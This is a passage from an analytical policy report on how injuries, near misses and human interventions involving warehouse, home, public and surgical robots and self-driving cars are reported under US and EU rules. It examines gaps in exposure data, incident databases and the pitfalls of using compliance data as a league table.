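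Site-wide injury rates are the obvious way to detect this kind of harm. An employer could report injuries by job and type from before and after it installed robots, without having to decide whether a robot caused any particular injury. The evidence would be statistical and would require comparison with other sites, but OSHA's logs already contain much of the data.

#### Which warehouses to compare, and what the logs leave out

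Amazon and the Senate staff use almost the same injury data and reach opposite conclusions. In 2023 Amazon's warehouses had 6.54 recordable injuries per 100 workers. The average was 4.8 for all warehouses and 5.4 for those with at least 1,000 workers. Amazon prefers the average for large warehouses because its own buildings in that comparison have 1,400 workers on average. The staff reply that only 40% of Amazon's warehouses are that large, and that Amazon employs nearly 80% of everyone who works in a large American warehouse, so the average largely reflects Amazon's own injuries. The staff have the better argument. They calculate that Amazon's rate has been nearly double that of all other warehouses every year since 2017.

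The choice of starting year also affects how large an improvement appears. Amazon measures its improvement from 2019, when its injury rate was 24% higher than in 2017. Robot makers could easily do the same by measuring from the year of a troubled launch.

Some injuries may never enter the logs. An injury that needs only first aid isn't recordable, and Amazon has first-aid centres at many of its warehouses. The Senate staff quote safety workers who felt pressure to keep injured colleagues away from doctors. The staff also describe an OSHA inspection of a New York warehouse that had failed to record 11 injuries in about six weeks. They count record-keeping violations at 20 or more Amazon sites since 2022. Amazon denies hiding injuries and calls the violations minor clerical errors. It adds that the committee's 135 interviews covered about 0.018% of its front-line workforce.

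The interviews can't establish how common the pressure was, because people with a grievance are more likely to volunteer. OSHA's findings are better evidence of missing entries. But OSHA can penalise only record-keeping failures from the previous six months. Its maximum fine for a serious violation was a little over $16,000 in 2024, less than NHTSA can demand for a single crash report filed one day late.

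### The interventions that operators already count

Warehouses and factories collect a lot of data that never reaches OSHA. Amazon tracks how many items each worker handles per hour and how long each one spends away from a task. Workers can also report hazards, near misses and incidents on a system called Dragonfly. Amazon says it acted on more than 200,000 of their comments in 2023, but it did not say how many involved robots. Since it already tracks workers' picks per hour, Amazon could presumably also count how often a robot stops and waits for a worker.

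Humanoid makers also keep such counts because customers want to know how much help a robot needs. Figure ran its humanoids at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where they loaded sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture. In November 2025, Figure reported that the robots had operated for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, working ten-hour shifts on weekdays.

Figure tracked the time per cycle, the share of parts placed correctly and the number of human interventions. It published its targets, which were to place more than 99% of parts correctly and to have no interventions during a shift, but not the total number of interventions. At exactly 99%, the robots would have misplaced 900 of the 90,000 parts, or one every 83 minutes. If a person had to fix each one, a ten-hour shift would have included about seven interventions. With better accuracy, or a robot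 that could correct its own mistakes, the number could have been close to zero.

The BMW project therefore produced a measure of exposure that OSHA's records lack. Outsiders still can't calculate an intervention rate, and if Figure released one, they would have to rely on the company's definition of an intervention. A technician who restarts the software and a line worker who nudges a part into place have both intervened, but perhaps only the restart appears in the robot's log. A separate count by BMW's staff would have been a useful check.

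### The European Union's logs and incident reports

European law will soon require some of this record-keeping. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older machine-safety directive, applies from 20 January 2027 and covers industrial robots. Its safety requirements, in Annex III, include a log of data about "an intervention" and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on sale. The log must remain available for five years after each upload.

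The regulation's requirement to log interventions probably doesn't apply when a person helps a stuck robot. The regulation doesn't define "intervention", but a neighbouring requirement uses the word for changes to, or tampering with, a machine's hardware and software. If the word has the same meaning here, the log must include a technician altering a robot's safety settings, but not a worker pulling a box out of its gripper. The Commission could clarify this in guidance, and a manufacturer could log both.

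Annex III also requires certain machines to record data about their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. The rule applies to software that performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the arm. It may not cover a learned model that decides how to hold a knife if a separate system stops the arm.

Manufacturers don't have to send these logs to anyone. An authority can see them only by making a reasoned request, and only to check whether the machine meets the regulation's requirements. After a serious accident, investigators could use them to establish which version of the safety software was running. The logs won't help an authority notice a problem it doesn't already suspect, and researchers will have no access to them.

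Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to tell the authorities about a serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or serious damage to property. The provider generally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone died. But under the Act as adopted in 2024, AI inside a machine was high-risk only if it was a safety component or was itself the regulated product, and only if the law also required an outside body to assess that product. Many robots with learned control software would not have met both conditions.

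The 2026 amendments make the duty even less likely to apply to factory robots. They postpone the high-risk rules for AI in products until August 2028 and largely remove machinery from the Act's direct scope, leaving the Commission to add AI requirements through the Machinery Regulation. If a humanoid breaks a worker's arm in a German factory in 2027, its maker will probably not have to report the injury under the AI Act. The Commission could later add a similar duty to the machinery rules. Until then, authorities will depend mainly on the employer's accident report under national law, though separate EU notices cover accidents with consumer products.

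## Home and public-facing robots

Employers' injury logs don't cover robot accidents that hurt a family at home or a shopper in a shopping centre. Authorities mostly have to learn of these accidents from the robot's maker, a retailer, a hospital or online videos.

### The American duty to report hazards

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for most household goods, had no mandatory standard for home robots with AI in March 2026, according to *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (Ingold, 2026). But the agency's general reporting duty still applies to home robots because they are consumer products.

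Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires makers, importers, distributors and retailers to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) about a product with a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury. They must also report a product that creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Both duties apply even if nobody has been hurt. Companies must report within 24 hours of obtaining such information. A company that is unsure whether it must report can investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days.

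Companies must report every qualifying crash under NHTSA's order, but section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires them to report a hazard, not each incident it causes. Fifty complaints about the same loose joint can lead to a single report, so the number of reports is a poor measure of the number of injuries.

The legal meaning of "defect" suits robots with learned software fairly well. CPSC's interpretation of the law, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), gives the example of a garage fan that should switch on when carbon monoxide becomes dangerous but doesn't. The fan is defective even if nobody knows why it failed. By the same reasoning, a company couldn't avoid reporting just because its engineers can't explain why a neural network made a robot let go of a pan.

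A kitchen knife isn't defective for being sharp, because it has to be sharp to work. A robot maker could argue the same about a grip strong enough to open jars. CPSC would then weigh the grip's usefulness against its danger, including how obvious the danger is and who is exposed to it. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2008) complained that there was no objective standard for when companies must report a defect or an unreasonable risk, and the criteria are still open-ended. CPSC advises "when in doubt, report", and a company can do so while denying that its product is defective.

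CPSC's rules are stricter than NHTSA's for companies that do not look for accidents. Ford could remain unaware of a fatal crash without breaking NHTSA's order, but CPSC treats a company as knowing whatever it would have found by checking complaints with due care. It is less clear whether a robot maker must also search its robots' data for accidents that nobody has complained about. It is also unclear whether the reporting duty covers prototypes, such as the Figure 03 humanoids that Figure placed in homes for testing in late 2025, because the rules apply to products "distributed in commerce".

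Ingold argues that nobody knows which agency should receive reports about AI robots. That seems right for privacy violations and odd but harmless behaviour, which Ingold also wants companies to report. But for a defect that could injure someone at home, the agency is clearly CPSC.

#### What CPSC can publish

Section 6(b)(5) of the same Act generally prevents CPSC from publishing a company's report unless the manufacturer consents or the agency has filed a legal complaint about the product, reached a settlement that remedies the problem, or published a public health or safety finding. Even a retailer generally has to ask the manufacturer whether it has already reported a fault.

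Some secrecy is reasonable because many of the reports turn out to need no corrective action. But in the meantime, a parent can buy a robot without knowing that its maker has warned the government about it. Researchers also can't study these reports the way they studied surgical robot reports in the FDA's database.

#### Injuries seen in hospitals

Hospital emergency rooms are another source from which CPSC can learn of defects without depending on the manufacturer, according to the American Pet Products Association. The agency's National Electronic Injury Surveillance System collects records from a sample of roughly 100 hospitals, and CPSC uses them to estimate national injury totals.

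A sample of the country's emergency visits works well for tracking injuries from ladders and bicycles, but poorly for a product that few people own. Suppose the sample captures 2% of visits. If home robots send ten people to hospital in a year, there is an 82% chance that none appears in the sample. If they injure 1,000 people, about 20 would appear, which is enough to notice a problem but not to compare several makers. Patients also may not know whether software or a remote operator was moving the robot.

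### Peloton and the cost of reporting late

Peloton, an American maker of exercise equipment, sold a treadmill called the Tread+ that could pull people, pets and objects under its rear end. According to CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023), the company began receiving reports of such incidents in December 2018. By the time it told CPSC in March 2021, it had more than 150 reports, including 13 injuries and the death of a child. Arnold & Porter (2023) describes CPSC's allegation that Peloton had moved a warning label to the rear of the treadmill and evaluated a design change years before it notified the agency. Peloton recalled the treadmill two months after notifying CPSC.

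Peloton agreed to pay $19.065 million for two violations, reporting late and distributing 38 of the treadmills after the recall. CPSC explained that this was why the total exceeded the legal maximum for a single violation.

A more recent penalty was for late reporting alone. In August 2026 Johnson Health Tech Trading agreed to pay $16.875 million over treadmills that sped up, stopped or changed speed without a command from the user. CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026) reports at least 874 complaints and 71 injuries between March 2018 and October 2022. The company changed its production twice in 2021 to reduce the problem but did not immediately report it.

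The penalty is about 11 times what NHTSA fined Cruise, so CPSC can impose large fines for late reporting when it discovers it. Both treadmill companies had long lists of customer complaints, which made it fairly easy to prove what they knew.

When a treadmill maker like Johnson changes its production design, the thousands of old machines already in people's homes keep generating complaints. A robot maker can send a software update overnight to every robot it has sold, so the complaints may stop before anyone outside the company sees a pattern. CPSC already includes safety-related design changes among the information that companies should evaluate when deciding whether to report. It would help if the agency clarified that these changes include software updates.

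### The European accident notice

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation has applied since December 2024. Article 20, in the consolidated text from EUR-Lex (2026), requires a manufacturer that learns of an accident caused by its product to notify the authorities of the country where it happened "without undue delay". The rule covers accidents that kill someone or seriously affect a person's health or safety, even temporarily. The manufacturer must identify the product and describe the circumstances of the accident, if it knows them, but the article doesn't specifically require it to report the software version or who was controlling the robot.

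The manufacturer does not have to decide whether the robot was defective, which avoids much of the argument in the American system. Under Article 9, a manufacturer that has reason to believe a product is dangerous must also correct the problem, warn consumers and inform the authorities immediately, whether or not there has been an accident.

Companies file both kinds of notice on the Safety Business Gateway website. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the practical implementation of the Safety Business Gateway* (2025) confirm that the accident duty covers all products, including those with their own EU safety laws, such as machinery. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its legally responsible representative in the EU must make sure someone files the notice.

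Under the guidelines, each national authority sees only the notices sent to its own country, companies see only their own, and the public sees none of the accident notices. If one model of robot broke a child's finger in each of five countries, each authority would learn of only one accident. Only the manufacturer and the Commission, which runs the website, could see all five. Countries do share information about corrective measures, but only after someone has identified the danger.

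Manufacturers must also give customers a way to report accidents, and must investigate complaints and keep an internal register of them. An authority can demand details of complaints and known accidents, which could reveal a great deal about a home robot, but it first needs a reason to ask. EU machinery law will also require some robots to keep logs, with similar limits on access.

Another law covers security problems. Since September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, according to Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026). If a hacker takes over a home robot through such a flaw, the manufacturer may therefore have to report the flaw even if the robot hurts nobody.

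### Three events under both laws

The table applies the American and European rules to three events with a household robot. Some of the answers are judgement calls.

| Event | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot breaks a child's finger | Probably a report. CPSC presumes that a fracture is a serious injury, but the maker still has to judge whether the robot has a defect or creates an unreasonable risk | Probably an accident notice, as long as a broken finger counts as a "serious" effect on health |
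| It drops a pan of hot water and nobody gets hurt | A report if the drop points to a defect that could cause severe burns | No accident notice, but a report if the maker has reason to believe the robot is dangerous |
| A remote operator stops it just before it hits someone | A report if the event points to a defect that could cause substantial harm or to an unreasonable risk | The same as for the pan |

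European law deals better than American law with the child's broken finger. The American maker might argue that the child put a hand into a moving joint, although CPSC also considers foreseeable misuse and whether children are likely to be near the product.

American law is probably better suited to incidents like a home robot dropping a pan, because the maker can report a possible defect without admitting that one exists. In Europe, reporting a dangerous product commits the maker to correcting it and warning customers, which gives the maker a reason to dismiss a single dropped pan as bad luck.

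Neither law deals well with the operator's stop. The person who nearly got hurt may not have noticed, so there may be no complaint. CPSC considers a company informed once the information reaches an employee who can be expected to understand its significance. A trained operator might well qualify, but the company could still argue that its safeguard had worked. If operators make 300 such stops a month, the company would struggle to deny that there is a hazard, but neither law specifies how many stops are too many or requires the company to report the number.

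### Remote operators in the home

The third event is realistic because people already operate home robots remotely. 1X's humanoid NEO was on sale by late October 2026, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра.

1X's staff can take control of its home robot, NEO, before it gets stuck. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes an "Expert Mode" in which the owner schedules a session and lists the harder tasks for the operator to do. The operator sees the home through the robot's cameras, although the owner can have people blurred and rooms put off limits. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, acknowledged that operators would do most of the work at first, The Jerusalem Post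 reported. In a test run with a Wall Street Journal reporter, NEO did none of its tasks autonomously, according to Fortune (2026). The robot can carry about 55 pounds and, according to Fortune, sometimes falls over.

Børnich has also said that NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. If this limit works, it makes the accident with the pan less likely. But a maker that relies on owners to follow it still has to consider what happens when somebody asks the robot to clear a hot stove.

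The other example is Unitree, a Chinese company whose R1 humanoid costs $4,900. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that Unitree tells customers most tasks will need teleoperation to train the robot. NEO's remote operator works for the manufacturer, which could easily record each session, but if a robot's owner teleoperates it, the manufacturer may have no record.

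No published figure seems to exist for how often, or for how many hours, people take control of either company's home robots. OODA Loop notes that 1X has not specified which of NEO's functions will be fully autonomous. The companies' videos are a poor substitute for this information. Some of NEO's actions in a demonstration video were pre-programmed or remotely controlled, according to a WIRED interview cited in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026). Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) covered the labelling of ten videos from robot makers. Three, all from Figure, stated that the robot was autonomous, one was partly labelled, five had no statement, and the site did not check the tenth, from 1X. The sample is small, and a label only shows what the company chose to claim.

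Even an honest count of interventions would be hard to interpret. If an operator loads the dishwasher remotely from two to three o'clock as planned, the robot has been teleoperated for an hour, but its software has not failed mid-task. It would make more sense to report hours of scheduled teleoperation separately from the times when a person had to take over or stop the robot.

The number of near misses that operators catch also depends on how much they watch. Suppose 1,000 home robots each work 20 hours a week and nearly hit someone once every 500 hours, or 40 times a week in total. Operators who watch a quarter of those hours will see about ten near misses. If the company later has them watch only 5% of the hours, they will see about two, an 80% drop even though the robots are no safer.

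### Accidents known mainly from video

The best available records of accidents in public are often databases built from news stories, and two of these cover robots. The AI Incident Database collects media reports, and human editors write its entries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that also starts from news articles, but AI writes the summaries and explains why each event counts as an "incident" (actual harm) or a "hazard" (possible harm). The OECD warns that the entries are not its official views.

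#### The kick in Xinjiang

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial-arts moves at an amusement venue in Xinjiang, in western China, kicked a boy in the abdomen. *Incident 1536* in the AI Incident Database describes the robot as "likely" a Unitree G1, reports the mother's statement that the boy was not seriously harmed, and notes that nobody has established the cause.

The software may have misjudged a movement, an operator may have started it at the wrong moment, or the boy may have walked into a kick that the robot performed as planned. The database lists both motion-control and teleoperation systems as possibly involved, so a researcher who counted accidents by that field could easily mistake possible involvement for confirmed involvement.

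The entry draws on five media reports, but they aren't five independent accounts. At least some relied on a video that was already circulating online, and the boy's mother had posted one. The entry is still useful for venue safety, because children were reportedly standing close to a kicking robot without clear barriers. A venue can fix that without knowing who or what controlled the leg.

#### The collision in Chengdu

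The OECD's monitor gives less detail about a humanoid that hit and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu, an accident reported in February 2026. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* names neither the model nor the operator, yet attributes the injury to a malfunction. The same entry also covers a separate incident in Shenzhen, where a robot from the Chinese company XPeng fell on stage. Counting entries would therefore miss one of the two events, and a reader might assume that XPeng's robot had injured somebody.

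#### When the robot copies a person

An incident in December 2025 shows why the control mode matters. During a test, a Unitree G1 that was copying a person's movements kicked an engineer. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* treats this as an AI malfunction. But one of the articles it cites describes full-body teleoperation, and another has a headline about a robot that kicks "its teleoperator". The robot may have accurately copied a human kick after a slight delay. The delay could still be a dangerous technical fault, but it would not show that the software initiated the kick.

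The monitor's AI also labelled each of the 21 articles in this entry. It labelled 16 as reports of an incident and one as a report of a hazard, on the grounds that no injury was reported. The other four were general articles about robots or technology trends. Its explanations of the cause include a timing delay and an error in measuring distance. These are interpretations of news stories about the same kick, not findings from separate investigations.

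#### The Unitree H1 on a crane

In 2025 a Unitree H1, a larger humanoid, thrashed its limbs during a test while hanging from a small crane. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* records damaged equipment and a near miss for the technicians, but no injuries. The property damage is enough to make this an incident, but the monitor's AI based its label mostly on the danger to the technicians. Applying the same reasoning to a case with no damage would classify a near miss as an incident, the same category as an injury.

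Another entry from 2025, OECD's *Violent AI Robot Incident in a Chinese Factory*, describes footage of an unnamed robot attached to a crane. This may be the same event, in which case the monitor has counted it twice. The AI-written text refers to an "attack" and to the robot "attempting to free itself". It lists physical injury among the harms but doesn't describe any, and it lists democracy among the principles at stake. A robot hanging from a crane can flail because its balance software keeps correcting for a fall that isn't happening. Without the robot's data, calling its movements aggressive is a guess based on video.

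#### Counting falls as harm

The monitor's definition of harm can also be broad. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* covers several failures during preparations for a robot sports event and a conference in 2026, and it counts damage to the robot as harm to property. By that standard, almost any fall that cracks a humanoid's casing is an incident. Robots fall often at sports events, so a safety regulator that adopted this definition would mostly collect reports from those events.

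None of these entries includes exposure data, so nobody can calculate an accident rate from them. The number of articles isn't a useful measure either. The AI Incident Database holds 27 reports about a security robot that bruised a child in 2016 and five about the kick in Xinjiang, probably because the earlier accident was more novel.

### The Knightscope robot that registered no alert

On 7 July 2016, a Knightscope K5, a wheeled security robot that the company rents out, collided with a small child while patrolling a shopping centre. The accident is one of the few for which the company involved published its own account. Knightscope (2016) said that the child ran towards the robot, which veered left to avoid him, and that he then ran backwards into its front. The robot stopped and the child fell. He had a scraped leg and a bruise with minor swelling. The AI Incident Database's title for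 the event is "Security Robot Rolls Over Child in Mall". Knightscope's account doesn't say that the robot rolled over him, and the title doesn't indicate that the facts are disputed.

Knightscope stressed that the robot's sensors had registered no vibration alert and that its motors had not faulted, as they would on meeting an obstacle. The company evidently thought this supported its version of events, and the contact may well have been light. But the sensors may also have been bad at detecting contact with a small child. Either way, the robot bruised the child without producing the alert meant to indicate a collision, and it resumed its patrol once the path was clear. A reporting scheme that relied only on automatic alerts would have missed the accident.

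Knightscope deserves some credit for publishing an exact time, a machine number and a measure of exposure. It said its robots had previously travelled more than 25,000 miles in over 35,000 hours without a reported incident. The two figures are consistent, since a robot moving at about 1 mph would cover that distance in about 25,000 hours and could have stood still for the other 10,000.

The figures are weak evidence that the robot is safe. With one accident in 35,000 hours, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in about 6,000 hours to one in more than a million. And "without any reported incidents" leaves out any accidents that nobody reported. If a robot can bruise a child without triggering an alert, the company would have known about earlier bumps only if the people involved had complained.

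Knightscope published its account voluntarily, and federal law probably would not require anyone to report the same accident today. OSHA's rules would not apply because the child was not a worker. CPSC's rules cover consumer products, and a security robot rented to a shopping centre probably isn't one. A humanoid performing in an American amusement park could fall into the same gap, even if CPSC's rules would cover the same model in a home.

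## What the seven cases share and where they differ

Seven sets of reporting rules have covered the cars and robots in these cases. The Cruise crash has no row in the table because it fell under NHTSA's order. Home robots have two rows, one for the United States and one for the European Union.

| Rules | Event that triggers a report | Who reports | Deadline | Exposure data | Outside checks | Publication |
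| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California disengagement reports, 2014–2025 | A test car leaves autonomous mode because of a failure or a safety need | Holders of testing permits | 1 January each year | Autonomous miles, by car and month | None routinely | Yes |
| NHTSA's order | A crash above set levels of harm, with automation engaged within the previous 30 seconds | Named car makers, developers and operators | 5 days, or the 15th of the next month | None | Comparison with police records, news and complaints | Yes, except for up to three fields |
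| California's 2026 rules | Crashes, immobilizations, system failures and hard braking, depending on the permit | Permit holders | NHTSA's deadlines for crashes; otherwise monthly or quarterly | Autonomous miles, by car for fleets | Police notices; sensor data and video on request | Companies must justify redactions in crash reports |
| FDA device reports | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it recurs | Makers, importers and hospitals | 5 working days to 30 days | None | Some inspections | Yes, apart from exemptions |
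| OSHA records | A work injury that needs more than first aid; urgent reports for the worst | Employers | 7 days to log; 8 or 24 hours if urgent | Hours worked by people, not robots | Some inspections | Injury data by site and a list of accidents |
| CPSC hazard reports | A defect or unreasonable risk that could injure someone | Makers, importers, distributors and retailers | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days to investigate | None | Hospital sample and complaints | Generally not |
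| EU accident notices | An accident that kills someone or seriously affects their health | The maker or its EU representative | "Without undue delay" | None | Authorities can demand complaint records | No |

Short deadlines have not ensured complete reports. Employers must report a death to OSHA within eight hours but need not mention that a robot was involved, and Cruise met a one-day deadline with a report that omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

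Only California collects exposure data for the machines themselves, and its new reporting has barely begun. Monthly filing started on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

### Five patterns and their exceptions

Five explanations for poor data come up again and again. The table gives a rough judgement of whether each one applies to each case.

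| Case | Reporter decides what counts | Exposure is missing | A label takes machines out of scope | Some reporters detect far more than others | Main reporter has something to lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disengagement reports | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| NHTSA's order | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Cruise crash | No | Not relevant | Partly | No | Yes |
| California's 2026 rules | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
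| Surgical robots | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Warehouse robots | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Home and public robots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Companies have the most discretion when a rule requires them to judge what might have happened. Under California's old rule, they had to decide whether safety had required a takeover, and under the FDA's, they decide whether a malfunction would be likely to hurt someone if it recurred. They have less discretion when the trigger is a crash or a lost fingertip. But a clear trigger ensures only that a company files a report, not that the report is complete, as the Cruise case shows. Companies may also be able to design a machine to stay just below a numerical trigger, such as California's for hard braking.

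NHTSA's cases against Tesla show that an investigation can proceed without exposure data, even when the missing data would make a comparison invalid. The disengagement reports included mileage but still weren't comparable, because Bosch and Waymo were counting different things. At Amazon's robotic warehouses, hours worked by people were probably a better denominator for injury rates than robot-hours, since many of the extra injuries seem to have come from the pace of human work.

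Tesla's customer cars were left out of California's disengagement reports because of how they were labeled, and rented security robots probably fall outside CPSC's rules for the same reason. California can now challenge a maker's label. The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the January draft of its new rules, lets the agency use any relevant information, including demonstrations and news coverage, to decide whether a car is Level 3 or above. The final version keeps this provision, but it won't cover a car that really does need a supervising driver.

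OSHA's records have the opposite problem. They cover injuries from any machine, so a maker can't avoid coverage by calling its product something else, but researchers have to search by keyword to find the injuries involving robots. Surgical robots have also remained classified as medical devices.

Differences in detection matter most for privately owned machines, whose makers may have to rely on customers to tell them about incidents. But a company that detects problems well may still report them badly. Cruise had the full video of the dragging before it filed its report. Intuitive's own database showed far more problems during surgery than the FDA's did, though many of them probably didn't have to be reported.

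The main reporter has something to lose in all seven cases, so self-interest can't explain why some schemes produced better data than others. The errors also don't always favour the company. Apple called its own early counts over-inclusive, and Tesla listed a hospitalization after one of its robotaxis hit a pothole. Self-interest is a good reason to check reports, but some would be missing even if everyone were honest. The FDA, for example, found that hospital staff often didn't know the reporting rules.

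Home and public robots are the only case with a "yes" in every column, which is a bad sign for general-purpose robots in homes. Workplace robots should be easier to track because employers already keep injury records.

### Compliance data as a league table

*Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, February 2021) ranked Waymo first in California, with 29,944.69 miles per disengagement, and Cruise second, with 28,520.34. The two figures differ by about 5%. A fleet that drives 600,000 miles at one disengagement per 30,000 miles has 20 disengagements. One more, perhaps because a driver was nervous, would lower its figure by about 5% and could reverse a ranking this close.

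Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that people often misread compliance data in this way. The data may be accurate and useful for monitoring, but they can't support a claim that one system is safer than another unless someone has shown that the measurement fits the claim. The paper describes four kinds of mismatch.

A construct mismatch occurs when the event counted does not measure the ability people want to compare. For example, disengagement counts measure how often autonomous mode ended, which depends on the test driver's caution as well as the car's safety.

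An exposure mismatch occurs when the systems being compared had different opportunities to fail, or when nobody knows what those opportunities were. Even with good mileage data, severe crashes are so rare that demonstrating a difference would take hundreds of millions of miles, according to Lin and colleagues.

A domain mismatch occurs when someone applies a result outside the conditions that produced it, or compares systems that worked in different conditions. Suppose maker A's robots work 90,000 hours in warehouses and 10,000 in kitchens, and have one incident per 1,000 hours in warehouses and ten per 1,000 hours in kitchens, for a total of 190. Maker B's robots work 10,000 hours in warehouses and 90,000 in kitchens, and have 0.8 and 8 incidents per 1,000 hours, for a total of 728. B's robots have 20% fewer incidents per hour in both places, but their overall rate is nearly four times as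 high.

A capture mismatch comes from how organisations produce data, including what they log, how they classify it and who can see it. The company that operates a system usually has both the best data and the strongest interest in the result. Lin and colleagues give the example of Waymo's comparisons with human drivers, which Waymo's own mileage records made possible. Outsiders need to know the methods behind such comparisons and, ideally, repeat the analysis.

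The proposed remedy is an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what must be true before anyone uses operational data to compare systems. Its five requirements correspond to the four mismatches, with two requirements covering capture. An evaluator would have to define the ability being measured and explain why the count measures it, choose a denominator, specify the operating conditions, document how events enter the data, and state who has access, how the comparison group was chosen and how independent the evaluation is. Crowe's ranking would not meet the first requirement if someone used it to rank safety.

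Under the proposal, evaluators start with the claim they want to test, and developers plan for that test before deployment. This early planning is the most useful part of the proposal, because if a robot's log doesn't record whether software or a remote operator was moving the arm, nobody can recover that fact two years later.

Lin and colleagues' paper is conceptual and has no new data. They don't measure how often people misread compliance data or test whether a contract would prevent this. The contract also has no rule for how closely two systems' conditions must match, so a company could reject every unfavourable comparison by arguing that no two fleets do quite the same work. Warnings alone have not worked well so far, since people ranked companies by their disengagements despite the California DMV's caution.

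### Goodhart's law and three ways a rate can fall

A measure tends to stop being a good measure once people treat it as a target (Goodhart's law), and disengagement rates were clearly vulnerable to this. Claims Journal noted in 2020 that companies questioned the value of the disengagement data, but that no other standardized measure of self-driving technology existed.

An improvement in a published figure can be real, though people often use the law to dismiss any such improvement. A published rate is the average true rate across a company's robots' tasks, multiplied by the share of events that the company records. It can fall because the robots got better, because the company changed how it uses them, or because it changed what it records. In the table, an invented company halves its rate of interventions per 100 hours in each of these ways.

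| Change | True rate in kitchens | True rate in storerooms | Share of hours in kitchens | Share of interventions recorded | Published rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (first year) | 10 | 2 | 50% | 100% | 6 |
| Better robots | 5 | 1 | 50% | 100% | 3 |
| Easier work | 10 | 2 | 12.5% | 100% | 3 |
| Narrower recording | 10 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 3 |

Separate rates for kitchens and storerooms would show the shift to easier work. An auditor could detect narrower recording by applying the first year's definition to a sample of the second year's raw logs. Apple's sudden improvement in 2018 is impossible to interpret, partly because Apple didn't publish figures for any single period under both its old and new definitions.

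If supervisors start waiting longer before they step in, the change is harder to detect, because interventions fall in both kitchens and storerooms, just as they would if the robots had improved. Data on the harm that interventions should prevent can help distinguish the two explanations. If interventions halve while the robots bump into people more often, the robots probably haven't improved. Repeating a fixed set of test tasks each year under the same supervision rules would also help.

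A gap between two measures of the same thing can sometimes suggest what to investigate. For example, the gap between Amazon's lost-time and recordable injury rates is a reason to check how often managers moved injured workers to light duty.

Regulators also change what gets recorded. California used to require companies with testing permits to report any collision that caused property damage, injury or death, according to the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions*. The state's 2026 rules use NHTSA's thresholds instead. If another driver bumped a test car at a red light and did $800 of damage, with no injury or tow, the company had to report it in 2025 but would not have to under the new rules. This change will account for part of any fall in California's crash reports after April 2026.

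Goodhart's law probably explains less of what happened with disengagement reports than it seems to. Google was already using a simulator to filter driver takeovers in its first report, before any rankings were published, although it may have expected them. Changes in how events are recorded can also raise a count, even though no maker benefits from a higher one. Reports about surgical robots increased after Intuitive changed how it reported broken cables.

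### Similar gaps in AI incident reporting

Software-only AI has many of the same problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviews how governments and independent groups define, monitor and report AI incidents. The OECD and the EU's AI Act define incidents mainly by harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database also includes near harm. If a remote operator stops a home robot just before it hits a child, the event could go into the database but would not meet the OECD's definition.

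Sidhu and colleagues think several ways of classifying causes and harms can coexist, because each is used to answer a different question. They see conflicting definitions of an incident as a bigger problem, because the definition determines who has a legal duty to report. The robot cases support this distinction. Researchers could reclassify the causes of disengagements years later, but they couldn't recover data on the takeovers that companies had decided not to report.

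Monitoring is inconsistent too. Sidhu and colleagues found clear reporting channels in the public safety policies of six of 11 AI developers, though internal practice may be better. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Operators constantly watch the computers that run those services, so a robot maker that relies on automatic alerts should expect to miss many incidents, as when the Knightscope robot failed to detect a child.

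The review treats the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements as a major gap. Standard requirements would help, but the FDA has had them for surgical robots from the beginning and has still received late and incomplete reports.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that reporting duties for general-purpose AI mostly use channels built for other purposes. The same is true of reporting duties for robots. The paper also cites a comparison of California's and the EU's AI laws, which found no way under either to count related incidents together when each is too small to report alone.

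Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. If a faulty software update makes 1,000 home robots drop a plate on the same day, an investigator looking for the defect needs one report that gives the number of robots affected. But anyone calculating an incident rate needs to count all 1,000 drops.

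## Which events, interventions and hours should be reported

A reporting scheme for general-purpose robots needs records of the harm they cause, the human interventions they require and the hours they operate. A regulator could define each of these in several ways, and experience with cars, surgical robots and warehouses suggests which definitions would cause the least trouble.

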